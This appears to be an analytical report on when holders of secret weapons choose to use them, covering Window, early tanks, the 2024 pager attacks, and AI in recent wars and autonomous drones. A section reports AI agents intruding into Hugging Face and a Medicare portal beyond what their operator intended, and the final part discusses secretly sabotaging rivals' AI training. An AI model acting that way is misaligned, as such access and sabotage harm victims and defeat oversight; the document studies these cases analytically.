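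The conclusion looks weaker now. During its trade dispute with the United States in 2025, China restricted rare-earth exports again, and some carmakers had to halt production for lack of magnets. The importers had known about this weakness for fifteen years but had not fixed it. Axelrod and Iliev probably set *S* too low, although they knew the case well and wrote only a few years after it.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, raise several other objections. They think the stakes are too poorly defined to measure, especially in politics, where people tend to describe every situation as vital. The model also draws each period's stakes independently, as if a crisis this month had no bearing on the stakes next month. And it doesn't explicitly account for the harm that discovery does to the attacker. Their example is the damage to relations between the United States and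 Germany after reports that American spies had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

Their own model replaces the stakes with a gain, *G*, that the attacker collects while the weapon works, and a loss, *L*, that follows once the victim discovers it. The value of first using the weapon at time τ is:

*V(τ) = (Pw)^τ G(τ) + Σ w^t [G(t)S^(t−τ) + L(t)(1 − S^(t−τ))], summed over every t after τ*

Here *L* is negative. If gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, Paulson and Griffin prove that the attacker should use the weapon immediately or never, because no better occasion is coming. Suppose the attacker gains 5 a year while the weapon works and loses 2 a year after it is discovered, with *S* at 0.8 and *w* at 0.9. The expected gains add up to 17.9 and the losses to 12.9, so using it now is worth 5. If the loss after discovery is 3 a year, the total is about −1.4, and the attacker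 should leave the weapon alone.

The formula mistakenly adjusts only the first period's gain for the chance that the weapon expires before use. The now-or-never rule still holds when later gains are adjusted too.

The two researchers also let the gain move up or down at random each period. They simulated 10,000 such paths over ten periods and recorded the best moment to use the weapon on each. This was usually the last period when the gain changed in small steps, and near the start when it changed in large ones. But they identified these moments with hindsight, which a real holder doesn't have. A holder who expects large swings normally has a reason to wait, because he can use the weapon if the gain rises and leave it unused if the gain falls.

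Neither model includes an opponent who also has secret weapons and faces the same choice, an extension Axelrod and Iliev left to future research. Both models also assume that the holder's own actions do not change the stakes. A use that ended the contest would break that assumption, because the holder would no longer care whether the weapon survived.

### Window

British bombers confused German radar by dropping Window, strips of metallised paper. A strip half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, gives a wavelength of 53.5 centimetres for the Würzburg, the radar the paratroopers had captured at Bruneval, so the strips were about 27 centimetres long. The strips also worked against the radar that German night fighters carried. A bundle weighing a few pounds spread into a cloud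 whose echo looked much like a bomber's.

Churchill, in *"Window" Reduces Bomber Losses* (1950), traces the idea to a suggestion Lord Cherwell made in 1937. Trials in early 1942 succeeded, and that April the chiefs of staff agreed to use it. Cherwell then pointed out that if the Germans copied the strips, they could blind the radar in British night fighters and the sets that aimed the guns. The chiefs withdrew their permission. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep the secret at least until it had an antidote.

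The secret of Window became common gossip in the RAF and even inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials tried to repair the damage by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, argued that this removed the main reason for waiting. But at a meeting in November nobody pressed hard to use Window, and the air staff postponed it again.

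Germany held back its own version, Düppel, for fear that Britain would copy it. According to O'Dell, experiments in 1942 so alarmed Göring that he banned further work, including work on countermeasures. The ban may have slowed the work on countermeasures but cannot have stopped it, because *Düppel considerations*, which summarises a wartime German account, records an order for immediate countermeasures in October 1942 and a test report in January 1943. The report suggested distinguishing aircraft from foil by their speed, since the strips only drift with the wind. Engineers demonstrated a device based on this idea on 10 August 1943, seventeen days after Britain first used the foil.

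Each side therefore knew the principle and hesitated to show the other how well it worked in practice. But foil mainly helps the attacker, so once both sides used it, the side sending more bombers would benefit more. By June 1943 the Air Ministry thought that Germany could send at most 75 to 100 long-range bombers against England in one effort, and could keep up steady attacks with only 10 to 15. Britain was sending several hundred in a night.

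Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that using Window between April and mid-July 1943 would have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. The chiefs of staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Most heavy bombers carried seven men, so Portal's lower figure represents about 1,600 airmen. Both estimates depend on the assumption, not yet tested in battle, that Window would save about a third of the aircraft then being lost.

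Practical problems added to the delay. When the air staff met in April 1943, the available foil was the wrong size and in short supply. The air staff still recommended starting on 1 May, but the chiefs of staff wanted to wait until Allied forces had landed in Sicily, in case the Germans used foil against the invasion. On 15 July, after the landings, Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried about new raids on British cities, and Churchill took responsibility for the decision himself.

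On the night of 24–25 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, and 12 did not return. British listeners heard German controllers panicking as their screens filled with false echoes. In three more raids over the next nine nights, the bombers destroyed much of the city and killed tens of thousands of people. The table gives O'Dell's loss rates for these raids and for comparable operations before and after them, and adds the average rates for two longer campaigns.

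| British operations | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, in similar weather | 7.2% |
| The Ruhr campaign, spring to July 1943 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, first raid with Window | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, second raid | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, third raid | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, fourth raid | 4.1% |
| All major raids on Germany, late July to mid-November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |

If the first Hamburg raid had suffered the previous year's loss rate of 7.2 per cent, Bomber Command would have lost 57 aircraft instead of 12. But much of the advantage disappeared within ten days. German controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole formation, which the cloud of foil helped them locate. By early 1944 most German night fighters had the SN-2 radar, which the strips did not affect because it used a longer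 wavelength.

Bomber losses in the four months from Hamburg were only slightly lower than in the Ruhr campaign, and in January 1944 they were higher. These figures contradict Churchill's account, in which losses fell to nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level. Some of the later raids went much deeper into Germany, so losses might have been even worse without Window. Window also continued to work against guns, which shows that a defender's countermeasure can restore one part of a defence but not another. On a night in March 1944 when wind scattered the foil, radar-directed guns accounted for 50 of the 72 bombers lost.

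The chief British fear was that Germany would copy Window, and the model has no term for this. A simple change would add the expected damage from a copy, *C*, to the price of use:

*s ≥ w(P − S)V + C*

In early 1942 *C* was large for Britain, because Germany still had a large bomber force and British night fighters had no protection against foil. Over the following year the German force shrank and British losses over Germany grew, which raised the left side of the inequality and lowered the right. The same changes made *C* larger for Germany, because any copy would help a growing British bomber force. Germany was right to hold back in 1943, but it should have worked openly and urgently on its defences.

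Churchill thought that Britain had released Window "at about the right time". That seems fair for the decision in 1942, but not for the wait in the spring of 1943. The concern about Sicily also seems exaggerated. By Churchill's account, Germany used its own foil only in the following winter and spring, months after Hamburg. If Britain had started in April and Germany had taken as long to follow, the Germans would not have used foil in the fighting in Sicily, although they might have hurried if they had expected an invasion.

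### Tanks on the Somme and at Cambrai

Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916, during the battle of the Somme in northern France. The army had 49, and about a third broke down or got stuck in the mud before the attack began. The rest frightened some German units and helped capture the village of Flers, but they were too few and too unreliable to break the German line.

In early 1916 Ernest Swinton, an officer who had promoted the tank from the start, had advised the army to keep the machines secret until it could use a large number in one surprise attack. French officials also asked the British to wait, because France was building its own tanks and wanted to share the surprise. Churchill, another early supporter of the tank, complained after the war that the army had revealed it for the sake of a few ruined villages.

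But Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander, was unwilling to keep the tank in storage when it might be useful and his infantry was attacking without it. His offensive had been going on since 1 July with enormous loss of life, and autumn rain would soon make the ground impassable. Thousands of factory workers and soldiers also knew about the tank by then, so he could not count on the secret lasting through the winter.

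In the model's terms, the tank had a fairly high *S*. German soldiers who knew about the tank still could not stop it with ordinary rifles, and better defences would take time to develop. By using it, the army gave up the shock of a completely unfamiliar weapon, which it could cause only once. But most of the tank's value did not depend on secrecy, so the army lost less by using it than Swinton's warning implied.

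Using the tank also taught the British how to improve it. They learned that the machines broke down constantly, that crews could barely see or breathe inside, and that heavily shelled ground was the worst place to send them. Within days Haig asked for 1,000 more. By 1917 the army had a better model, the Mark IV, whose thicker armour resisted the armour-piercing bullets that German troops had used against earlier tanks. An army can't learn this way from a weapon it keeps in storage, as the French kept the mitrailleuse before 1870. Neither Axelrod and Iliev's model nor Paulson and Griffin's includes this benefit.

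On 20 November 1917 the British attacked near Cambrai with more than 370 fighting tanks, over firm ground and without the long bombardment that usually warned the defenders. They advanced as much as five miles in a day, which was extraordinary on that front. The Germans had known about tanks for fourteen months but were still surprised, because they had not expected so many at that place and time. Like the Germans at Ypres in 1915, however, the British had too few reserves to exploit the gap, and a German counter-attack soon recovered most of the ground.

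The poor performance of the first tanks may even have helped. After seeing a few slow machines break down, German commanders gave tanks a low priority. Germany built only about 20 of its own and did not use them until 1918. Haig could not have planned on this reaction, and a more alarmed opponent might have spent those fourteen months preparing guns and crews to destroy tanks.

The early exposure hurt the French more than the British. When the French first used their tanks, in April 1917, German troops had already widened trenches and prepared artillery against them. France lost more than half of about 130 machines. Poor design contributed, since fuel tanks caught fire easily, and German guns might have destroyed many of the machines in any case. Still, Britain's earlier decision to use its tanks contributed to the French losses.

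Whether the army should have waited depends on what it would have done with the extra time. A first attack with hundreds of tanks in 1917 might have achieved more than Cambrai did. But the tanks would have been untested and their crews inexperienced, and Haig might not have ordered hundreds without seeing any in battle. The early attack seems defensible mainly as a trial, and a smaller one might have taught the same lessons.

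### The exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and in Syria. Israel had hidden explosives in them and arranged for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, to buy them for its members. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands.

Israel planned to set off the pagers just before a full-scale war, according to a report by the news site Al-Monitor cited by JNS, a news agency that covers Israel. The explosions would then have disabled many Hezbollah members and disrupted their communications when they most needed them. Israel reportedly decided to act sooner after at least two members became suspicious of the devices.

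Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) quotes an American official who called it "a use it or lose it moment". The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Israeli intelligence found on 11 September that some devices had gone to Iran for inspection. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met his security chiefs on 16 September to decide what to do, and the pagers exploded the following afternoon.

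This situation fits the model almost exactly. Once some pagers had exploded, every Hezbollah member would throw his away, so *S* was practically zero. An Israeli agent who used the name Michael confirmed this in an interview reported by Fortune (2024): "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that." Before anyone became suspicious, *P* was presumably high, since Hezbollah had been carrying the devices without finding the explosives. A low *S* and a high *P* both favour waiting. But an inspection in Iran could have reduced *P* to almost nothing within days.

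In the die example, with *S* at 0, *P* at 0.95 and *w* at 0.9, the best threshold is 4. If *P* falls to 0.2, the best threshold falls to 1, so the holder should act whatever the stakes. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on them. A higher risk of discovery may by itself give a holder who has waited for years good reason to act within hours.

The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Americans who spoke to Axios were partly passing on the reasons Israel gave them, and a sudden risk of discovery would also be a convenient excuse for not having warned an ally. According to The Times of Israel, the chiefs of military intelligence and the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, were already urging a short campaign against Hezbollah in August, so the inspection may have settled the date of an attack that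 some of them wanted anyway. But the reports agree that Israel acted earlier than it had planned, and the meeting five days after the discovery is consistent with that.

The model's weakest assumption is that the holder cannot control the stakes. Israel had been saving the pagers for a war, but it did not have to wait for one to start, because setting them off helped to bring it about. In the following days Israeli aircraft struck targets across Lebanon and killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. The fighting continued until a ceasefire in November.

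Michael also said that Israel had "already moved on to the next thing". He had an obvious motive for saying so. He wanted Hezbollah to feel vulnerable, and he described people in Lebanon who were afraid to turn on their air conditioners. If he was telling the truth, Israel had a successor ready or nearly ready, and it lost less by using the pagers than their *S* of zero suggests.

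## AI in recent wars and intrusions: what came to light, and how

Israel could not set off the pagers without showing Hezbollah what they were. In the preceding months, its forces had also been using AI to help choose what to bomb in Gaza, but a survivor looking at a crater could not tell whether software or a human analyst had picked the target. Armies have since used AI in an air war and in several kinds of drone, and reportedly in a raid. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also broken into computers, sometimes without their owners' knowledge. Outsiders learned about the military software mostly from people who disclosed it, and about the AI in Russian drones mostly from wreckage.

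### Choosing targets in Gaza

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is Israeli software that sorts intelligence and recommends targets for air strikes. The Israeli military described it on its own website in early November 2023, less than four weeks into the war. At the end of that month +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, ran accounts of the system by current and former intelligence officers. In April 2024 the magazine described a second system, Lavender, which officers said marked individual men as suspected militants. The military disputed that description.

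The official statement promoted the software's speed, while the officers described how people used it. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes a similar point in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). He says the military ran some tests and decided the margin of error was tolerable, and that operators then accepted the recommendations "pretty uncritically".

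Hamas could at most have noticed that the strikes came faster than in earlier wars. More aircraft, more analysts or looser rules about what counts as a target would have had the same effect. Reading about Habsora would not have helped Hamas much. To protect itself, an armed group needs to know which phone calls, movements or buildings lead the software to a target, and it cannot learn that from a general statement that the army uses AI.

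### Claude and the Caracas raid

On 13 February 2026, 41 days after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude in the operation, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data company that works for the Pentagon. Reuters could not immediately verify the Journal's report (Méndez and Babu, 2026, *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*).

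Accounts of what Claude did in the Maduro raid are vague and inconsistent. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) says the newspaper described AI targeting that helped with the bombing of several sites in Caracas. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* says it was unclear exactly how the forces used the model. Anthropic said it could not comment on any particular operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls the raid the first "confirmed" use of a large language model in a violent military operation, which overstates the evidence.

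The story came out during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, its supplier. Anthropic's rules forbid customers to use Claude for violence, weapons design or surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about the raid. Anthropic denied this and said the two companies had discussed only general limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Nobody has shown who spoke to the newspaper. But the military was using a commercial product whose maker had published rules about its use, whereas the firms that made radar valves in 1942 had no such rules. Employees of at least two companies could therefore have learned of the raid and had opinions about it.

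Venezuelan technicians could not have discovered Claude's role by examining their missile batteries, because Claude runs on computers far from the battlefield and better planning leaves no distinctive damage. In the weeks after the raid, Trump's talk of a "Discombobulator" led people to look for a device that disables electronics, and none of the proposed explanations required an AI model. The Journal then revealed that Claude had played some part, but did not show what it had contributed. The model itself was not secret, since anybody could buy access to a version of it.

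### American commanders in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Five days later US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, acknowledged that it was using a range of AI tools to manage data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The following week its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, praised the tools in a video. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that they did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always decide what to shoot.

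Cooper named no systems, but journalists reported that his forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Claude. Maven puts intelligence reports, surveillance footage and other data on one map and uses AI to detect targets. According to GZERO Media, Claude then helps recommend what to hit and with which weapon. Maven, which grew out of a project that the Pentagon started in 2017, was already public knowledge. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* quotes the Washington Post describing the combined system as a tool in daily use across most of the military.

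A more specific tool stayed out of the news for longer. On 12 May, 73 days into the conflict, Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee about software his special operations airmen had built on the first day. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that crews needed top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats, but people took 20 to 30 minutes to convert it to a lower classification and send it to a cockpit. The tool did this in two or three seconds.

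Conley said he had data showing that the tool had saved many aircraft, but he did not present the data, and he was speaking to senators who oversee his command. If he was right, Iranian missile crews would have seen some aircraft turn away before coming within range. They could not have told from this whether the pilot was responding to the tool, responding to an ordinary radar warning, or just being cautious. Iran would also have had no wreckage to examine from the aircraft that got home.

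### Whether the pace of bombing gave AI away

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls such a pace "unachievable by humans alone". If so, Iranian officers could have inferred from the number of strikes alone that the Americans were using AI.

The defence analyst John Arquilla offers a way to check this. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the average in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day, which allows just under three minutes for each:

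*86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 500 targets ≈ 173 seconds per target*

That would be the time available to a single team handling the targets one at a time. A hypothetical 50 teams working at once would each have about two hours and 24 minutes per target. Planners could also have chosen many of the first day's targets months earlier. Cooper described the opening assault as nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, and a large air force might manage that with more people and preparation. The pace was therefore weak evidence of AI use. The American services hope eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would give 50 teams only three minutes per target. An opponent facing that rate for days would have much better grounds to suspect AI.

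People also blamed AI for events in which it may have played no part. On the first day, an American missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, many of them children. Arquilla attributes the strike to an AI system that used data from before the school opened. GZERO Media reports that investigators blamed outdated intelligence, and it treats the case as an example of people blaming AI without evidence. Both explanations involve old data, and a human analyst with the same records could have made the same mistake, so the damage does not show whether AI was involved.

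Changes in Israel's missile warnings gave Iran a different clue that Israel was using AI. In Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn*, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, describes AI software that predicts where missiles will land, using records of roughly 60,000 earlier flights. Israeli civilians noticed that warnings came earlier and named the danger areas more precisely than in the war with Iran eight months before. Anyone in Tehran following the warnings could have noticed this too, though better radar might also have explained the change. Kochav and an executive of Elbit, an Israeli arms manufacturer, removed most of the doubt by discussing the technology while the fighting continued.

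The Americans were similarly unsure whether Iran had used commercial satellite images to choose targets. MizarVision, a Shanghai satellite company, had published free images of American bases in the region, with AI labels on the aircraft and missile batteries. Iran later attacked some of these sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. This suggests but does not prove that Iran used the images, because it had its own reasons to attack large American bases and other ways to find them.

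### Arquilla's argument that AI changed little

Arquilla thinks the American air campaign failed, and that AI could not have saved it. He argues that strategic bombing, attacking an enemy's homeland to make its government give in, has rarely won a war alone. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, but the Korean War still ended in a draw. They dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. He grants that bombing contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo in 1999, but says it did negligible damage to the hidden Serbian army. AI helps an air force find and hit targets faster, but that is of little use if hitting them does not make the government yield. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026) made an earlier version of this case during the war.

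If he is right, the Iran war is poor evidence about how visible a large AI advantage would be, because an advantage that has little effect gives observers little to notice. Iranian leaders faced heavier bombing of a kind they already knew about, and they did not give in, so no one needed a new explanation for the outcome.

However, a campaign can fail politically and still do heavy military damage. General Dan Caine told reporters in March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent since the start of the war and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. Some of the fall may be due to Iran saving its missiles for later, and nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed. Arquilla expects AI to matter far more in small drones that support troops and ships, and he thinks Ukraine has already shown this. His argument is strongest as a warning about what an army uses AI for.

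### AI processors in captured drones

Maven and Habsora run at headquarters, but a drone that chooses its own target has to carry a computer, which the enemy can recover if the drone fails to explode.

Russia displayed the V2U, a small propeller-driven attack drone, at a military event in Kazan in September 2024 and first used it in combat in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", had described captured ones by May, and Ukrainian military intelligence published its own examination on 9 June. The drone has a crude welded body, and Kyiv Post quotes Beskrestnov as saying that it attracts little interest at first glance but is "absolutely innovative" inside.

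The drone contained a good camera, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, a drive that could hold pictures of the terrain, and a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian intelligence concluded that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. But it also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which a person could use to fly it. In May Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and attacked vehicles and people near a market. He thought the drones had picked the targets. Long War Journal points out that if they did, the software may have confused civilian with military vehicles, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack both. A person may instead have controlled the drones through the modem, and the damage in the village would have been the same in all three cases.

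The Ukrainians learned more by comparing several wrecks than they could have from one. A photograph by Beskrestnov on Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, shows an empty space where earlier V2Us had carried the modem. Without a radio link, nobody could have been steering the drone. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes from the missing link, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Her caution is sensible, because a drone could also fly without a radio to coordinates entered beforehand, using its computer only to recognise the landscape on the way.

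Examining the hardware did not answer every question. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) notes that it was not clear what the Russians had trained the V2U to attack. Armoured vehicles are easy for software to recognise, but both armies were moving soldiers in civilian cars. Ukrainska Pravda's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Beskrestnov still did not know who developed or made the drone, although the Ukrainians had studied captured examples for months.

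Nvidia's small computers have turned up in other Russian weapons, and accounts differ on what they show. The Institute for Science and International Security reported one in the Lancet-3 attack drone and said it let the drone seek and track objects autonomously. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson, one of these computers, in a new version of the Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) says the drone can recognise and strike predefined targets. *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* (Litnarovych), which relies on the same agency, says only that experts believe the computer enables such functions. In August 2026 the agency found one in the S-71 cruise missile and said that it "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska,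 2026, *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. The Jetson is a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists and startups use it for many purposes. Finding one shows that the designers wanted to process images on board, but not how well their software works.

### The code in the Molniya

Ukrainian investigators of an attack in Zaporizhzhia, a city in the south-east, learned about more than the drone's hardware. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that Russian operators had selected the petrol station but left the drone to choose its exact target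 there, most likely the propane tanks.

The Ukrainians had some evidence before they looked inside the drones. About six had flown together without transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes that report. The wrecks had cameras but no antennas. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the deaths, and it dates the Russian tests in the city to May. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* shows that at one stage the case rested on the missing antenna, and no independent laboratory had confirmed the chip.

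Investigators found that the Russians had not encrypted the drone's computer, so they could view the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and read code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Nvidia identified the model of computer from photographs. The findings were public by 24 August, seven weeks after the deaths.

Defenders could use that list to disguise particular objects. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. They have also put up about 240 miles of netting, which works against piloted drones as well. But even if defenders know that a drone looks for propane tanks, they still cannot be sure how it will behave in an unfamiliar scene. An AI system of this kind derives its own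 rules from thousands of examples, and Kramer notes that nobody can fully predict what it will do. The investigators also could not say why the Russians had chosen petrol stations for their tests.

Most of this account comes from Ukrainian officials. They showed reporters two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, the radio silence, missing antennas and readable code support the same conclusion. If the Russians had encrypted the computer, the Ukrainians might have had only an informed guess, as they did with the V2U. The British had similar luck in 1939, when the German mines at Shoeburyness landed on mudflats and the falling tide uncovered them.

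Ukraine may have used such weapons much earlier. In June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that two years earlier, ten of its quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they met, and had killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats New Scientist's story with the caveat "if true". The company has a commercial interest in being first. Two deaths would hardly have stood out in a war full of piloted quadcopters, so Russia may have learned of the test only when the manufacturer described it.

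### Intrusions by AI agents

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against companies and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September.

The supplier was well placed to notice because the group was using its service. A victim normally sees only the activity on its own network, which could also be the work of people using ordinary automated tools. If the group had run a model on its own computers, no supplier would have been watching, and the victims would have had to recognise the AI themselves.

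OpenAI did not intend its agents' intrusions in 2026, so at first it knew no more about them than the victims did. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In another case, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI did not learn of this until August.

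OpenAI had records of its agents' activity that no outside investigator would have had. Even so, identifying the attacker in July took longer than Hugging Face took to report an attack. This may be partly because OpenAI had little reason to search the records until it heard about the intrusion. The victim of a deliberate attack would have to trace it without such records, and the attacker would be hiding.

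### Exposure by type of use

None of these cases involved a large AI lead that its holder was trying to conceal. Claude was on the market, the Pentagon had been working on Maven publicly for years, and the Russian drones used a computer that anyone can buy. Commanders often had more to gain from boasting about AI than from hiding it. The table leaves out any use that is still secret, so its intervals are probably too short.

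| Type of use | How it came to light | How long it took | Could the opponent have told from the effects alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending targets in Gaza | The military's website, then intelligence officers | Under four weeks into the war for the website, under eight for the officers | No |
| Unknown role in the Caracas raid | Unnamed sources in a newspaper | 41 days | No |
| Finding and ranking targets in Iran | Commanders' statements | Five days | The pace was a weak clue |
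| Sending threat warnings to American aircrew | A general's testimony | 73 days | No |
| Ukrainian quadcopters choosing targets | The manufacturer | About two years | Probably not |
| Russian V2U choosing targets | Captured drones | Three to four months | No, but missing modems later helped |
| Russian Molniya choosing targets | Radio silence, wreckage and readable code | Seven weeks from the deaths to publication | In part, from the radio silence |
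| Espionage with Claude | The model's supplier | Two months from detection to publication | Probably not |
| Unintended attack on Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI's own investigation | Three days to disclosure, seven to trace the agents | The attack was visible, but its source was not |
| Unintended access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI learned of it later | At least six weeks | Unknown |

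## Would using a large AI lead reveal it, and when would its holder use it?

By 2026, rivals could buy or roughly match most of the AI that armies were known to have used in war. A state with a large AI lead would have systems that its rivals could not match. It would want to hide each product of the lead, such as an attack program, a war plan or a new drone, and it might also want to hide how capable the AI system behind those products had become. A rival that learned how capable the system was would have no quick remedy, because patches and jammers could not offset the state's advantage in research.

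### What a rival would see

Help with planning would leave the least evidence. An AI system might suggest where to attack and which enemy commander was likely to hesitate, but human officers would give the orders and ordinary forces would carry them out, so the rival would have no new weapon to capture. If the rival's army lost ten battles in a row that its own staff had judged even, the staff would be right to look for a cause, since luck alone would produce that result about once in a thousand times (½^10 = 1/1,024). But they would probably suspect a spy or a broken cipher first, because spies and codebreakers have produced such runs of success before.

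A cyberattack leaves more behind, because the victim receives a copy of the code. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a researcher at RAND, asked US senators to imagine a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of mental tasks. A state with such a model could break into a few networks a year and make each intrusion look like the work of a skilled human team. It could also attempt what Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. An attack that used hundreds of unknown flaws at once would be hard to pass off as human work, though a patient agency might have collected the flaws over many years.

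A rival's AI may be the easiest target to attack unnoticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. If an attacker secretly sabotaged the training, the engineers might blame their data or their methods, as the victims of fast16 may have blamed their designs. The paper suggests such sabotage as a way to stop a leader, but a leader could also use its lead to sabotage its pursuers, which would prolong that lead.

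Autonomous forces are harder to hide. A state could conceal a few hundred drones, but a force large enough to change a war needs factories, test ranges and trained crews, and satellites can photograph many of these. The enemy will also recover wrecks, as the Ukrainians did with the V2U. But a wreck contains only the software that steers that drone, not the much larger system in a distant data centre that designed the drone or planned its route.

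New kinds of weapon vary the most in how easily rivals would notice them. Hendrycks and his co-authors list devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a missile shield, and methods of finding every hidden submarine or mobile missile launcher. A device that destroyed a city's electronics would be obvious on first use. A method of finding submarines could work for years before anyone noticed, as American tracking did in the 1960s, because the holder can follow a submarine without sinking it. A missile shield has to be on the ground or in orbit, where rivals can watch the tests. Even a rival that noticed one of these weapons might still wonder whether people or an AI system had invented it.

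### The product and its source

One reason to expect use to reveal the lead is that other governments are already looking for it. The US Navy misjudged the Type 93 torpedo because its officers initially thought such a weapon almost impossible. No major government would think that about AI, since companies announce their models, sell access to them and publish their test scores. An officer facing an unexplained attack in 2026 would suspect AI early, and perhaps too early, like the people who blamed AI for the missile strike on the school in Minab. If the attack's results were also unlike anything human experts had achieved, few other explanations would remain.

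The history of naval mines supports the opposite view. Britain mastered Germany's magnetic mine within months but learned almost nothing about what its designers would make next, and was unprepared for the acoustic mine. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up every later military invention. A state with such a system could reveal one weapon after another and replace each before its rivals had finished building defenses against it. To hide the system, it could also restrict its attacks to methods that human experts already knew. That would leave some of the AI's ability unused, much as the limits on Fido let some U-boats escape.

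By Green and Long's reasoning, a holder with many substitutes for a capability loses little by revealing it. A large AI lead would continually supply substitutes, so its holder would have less reason than most to keep any one capability secret.

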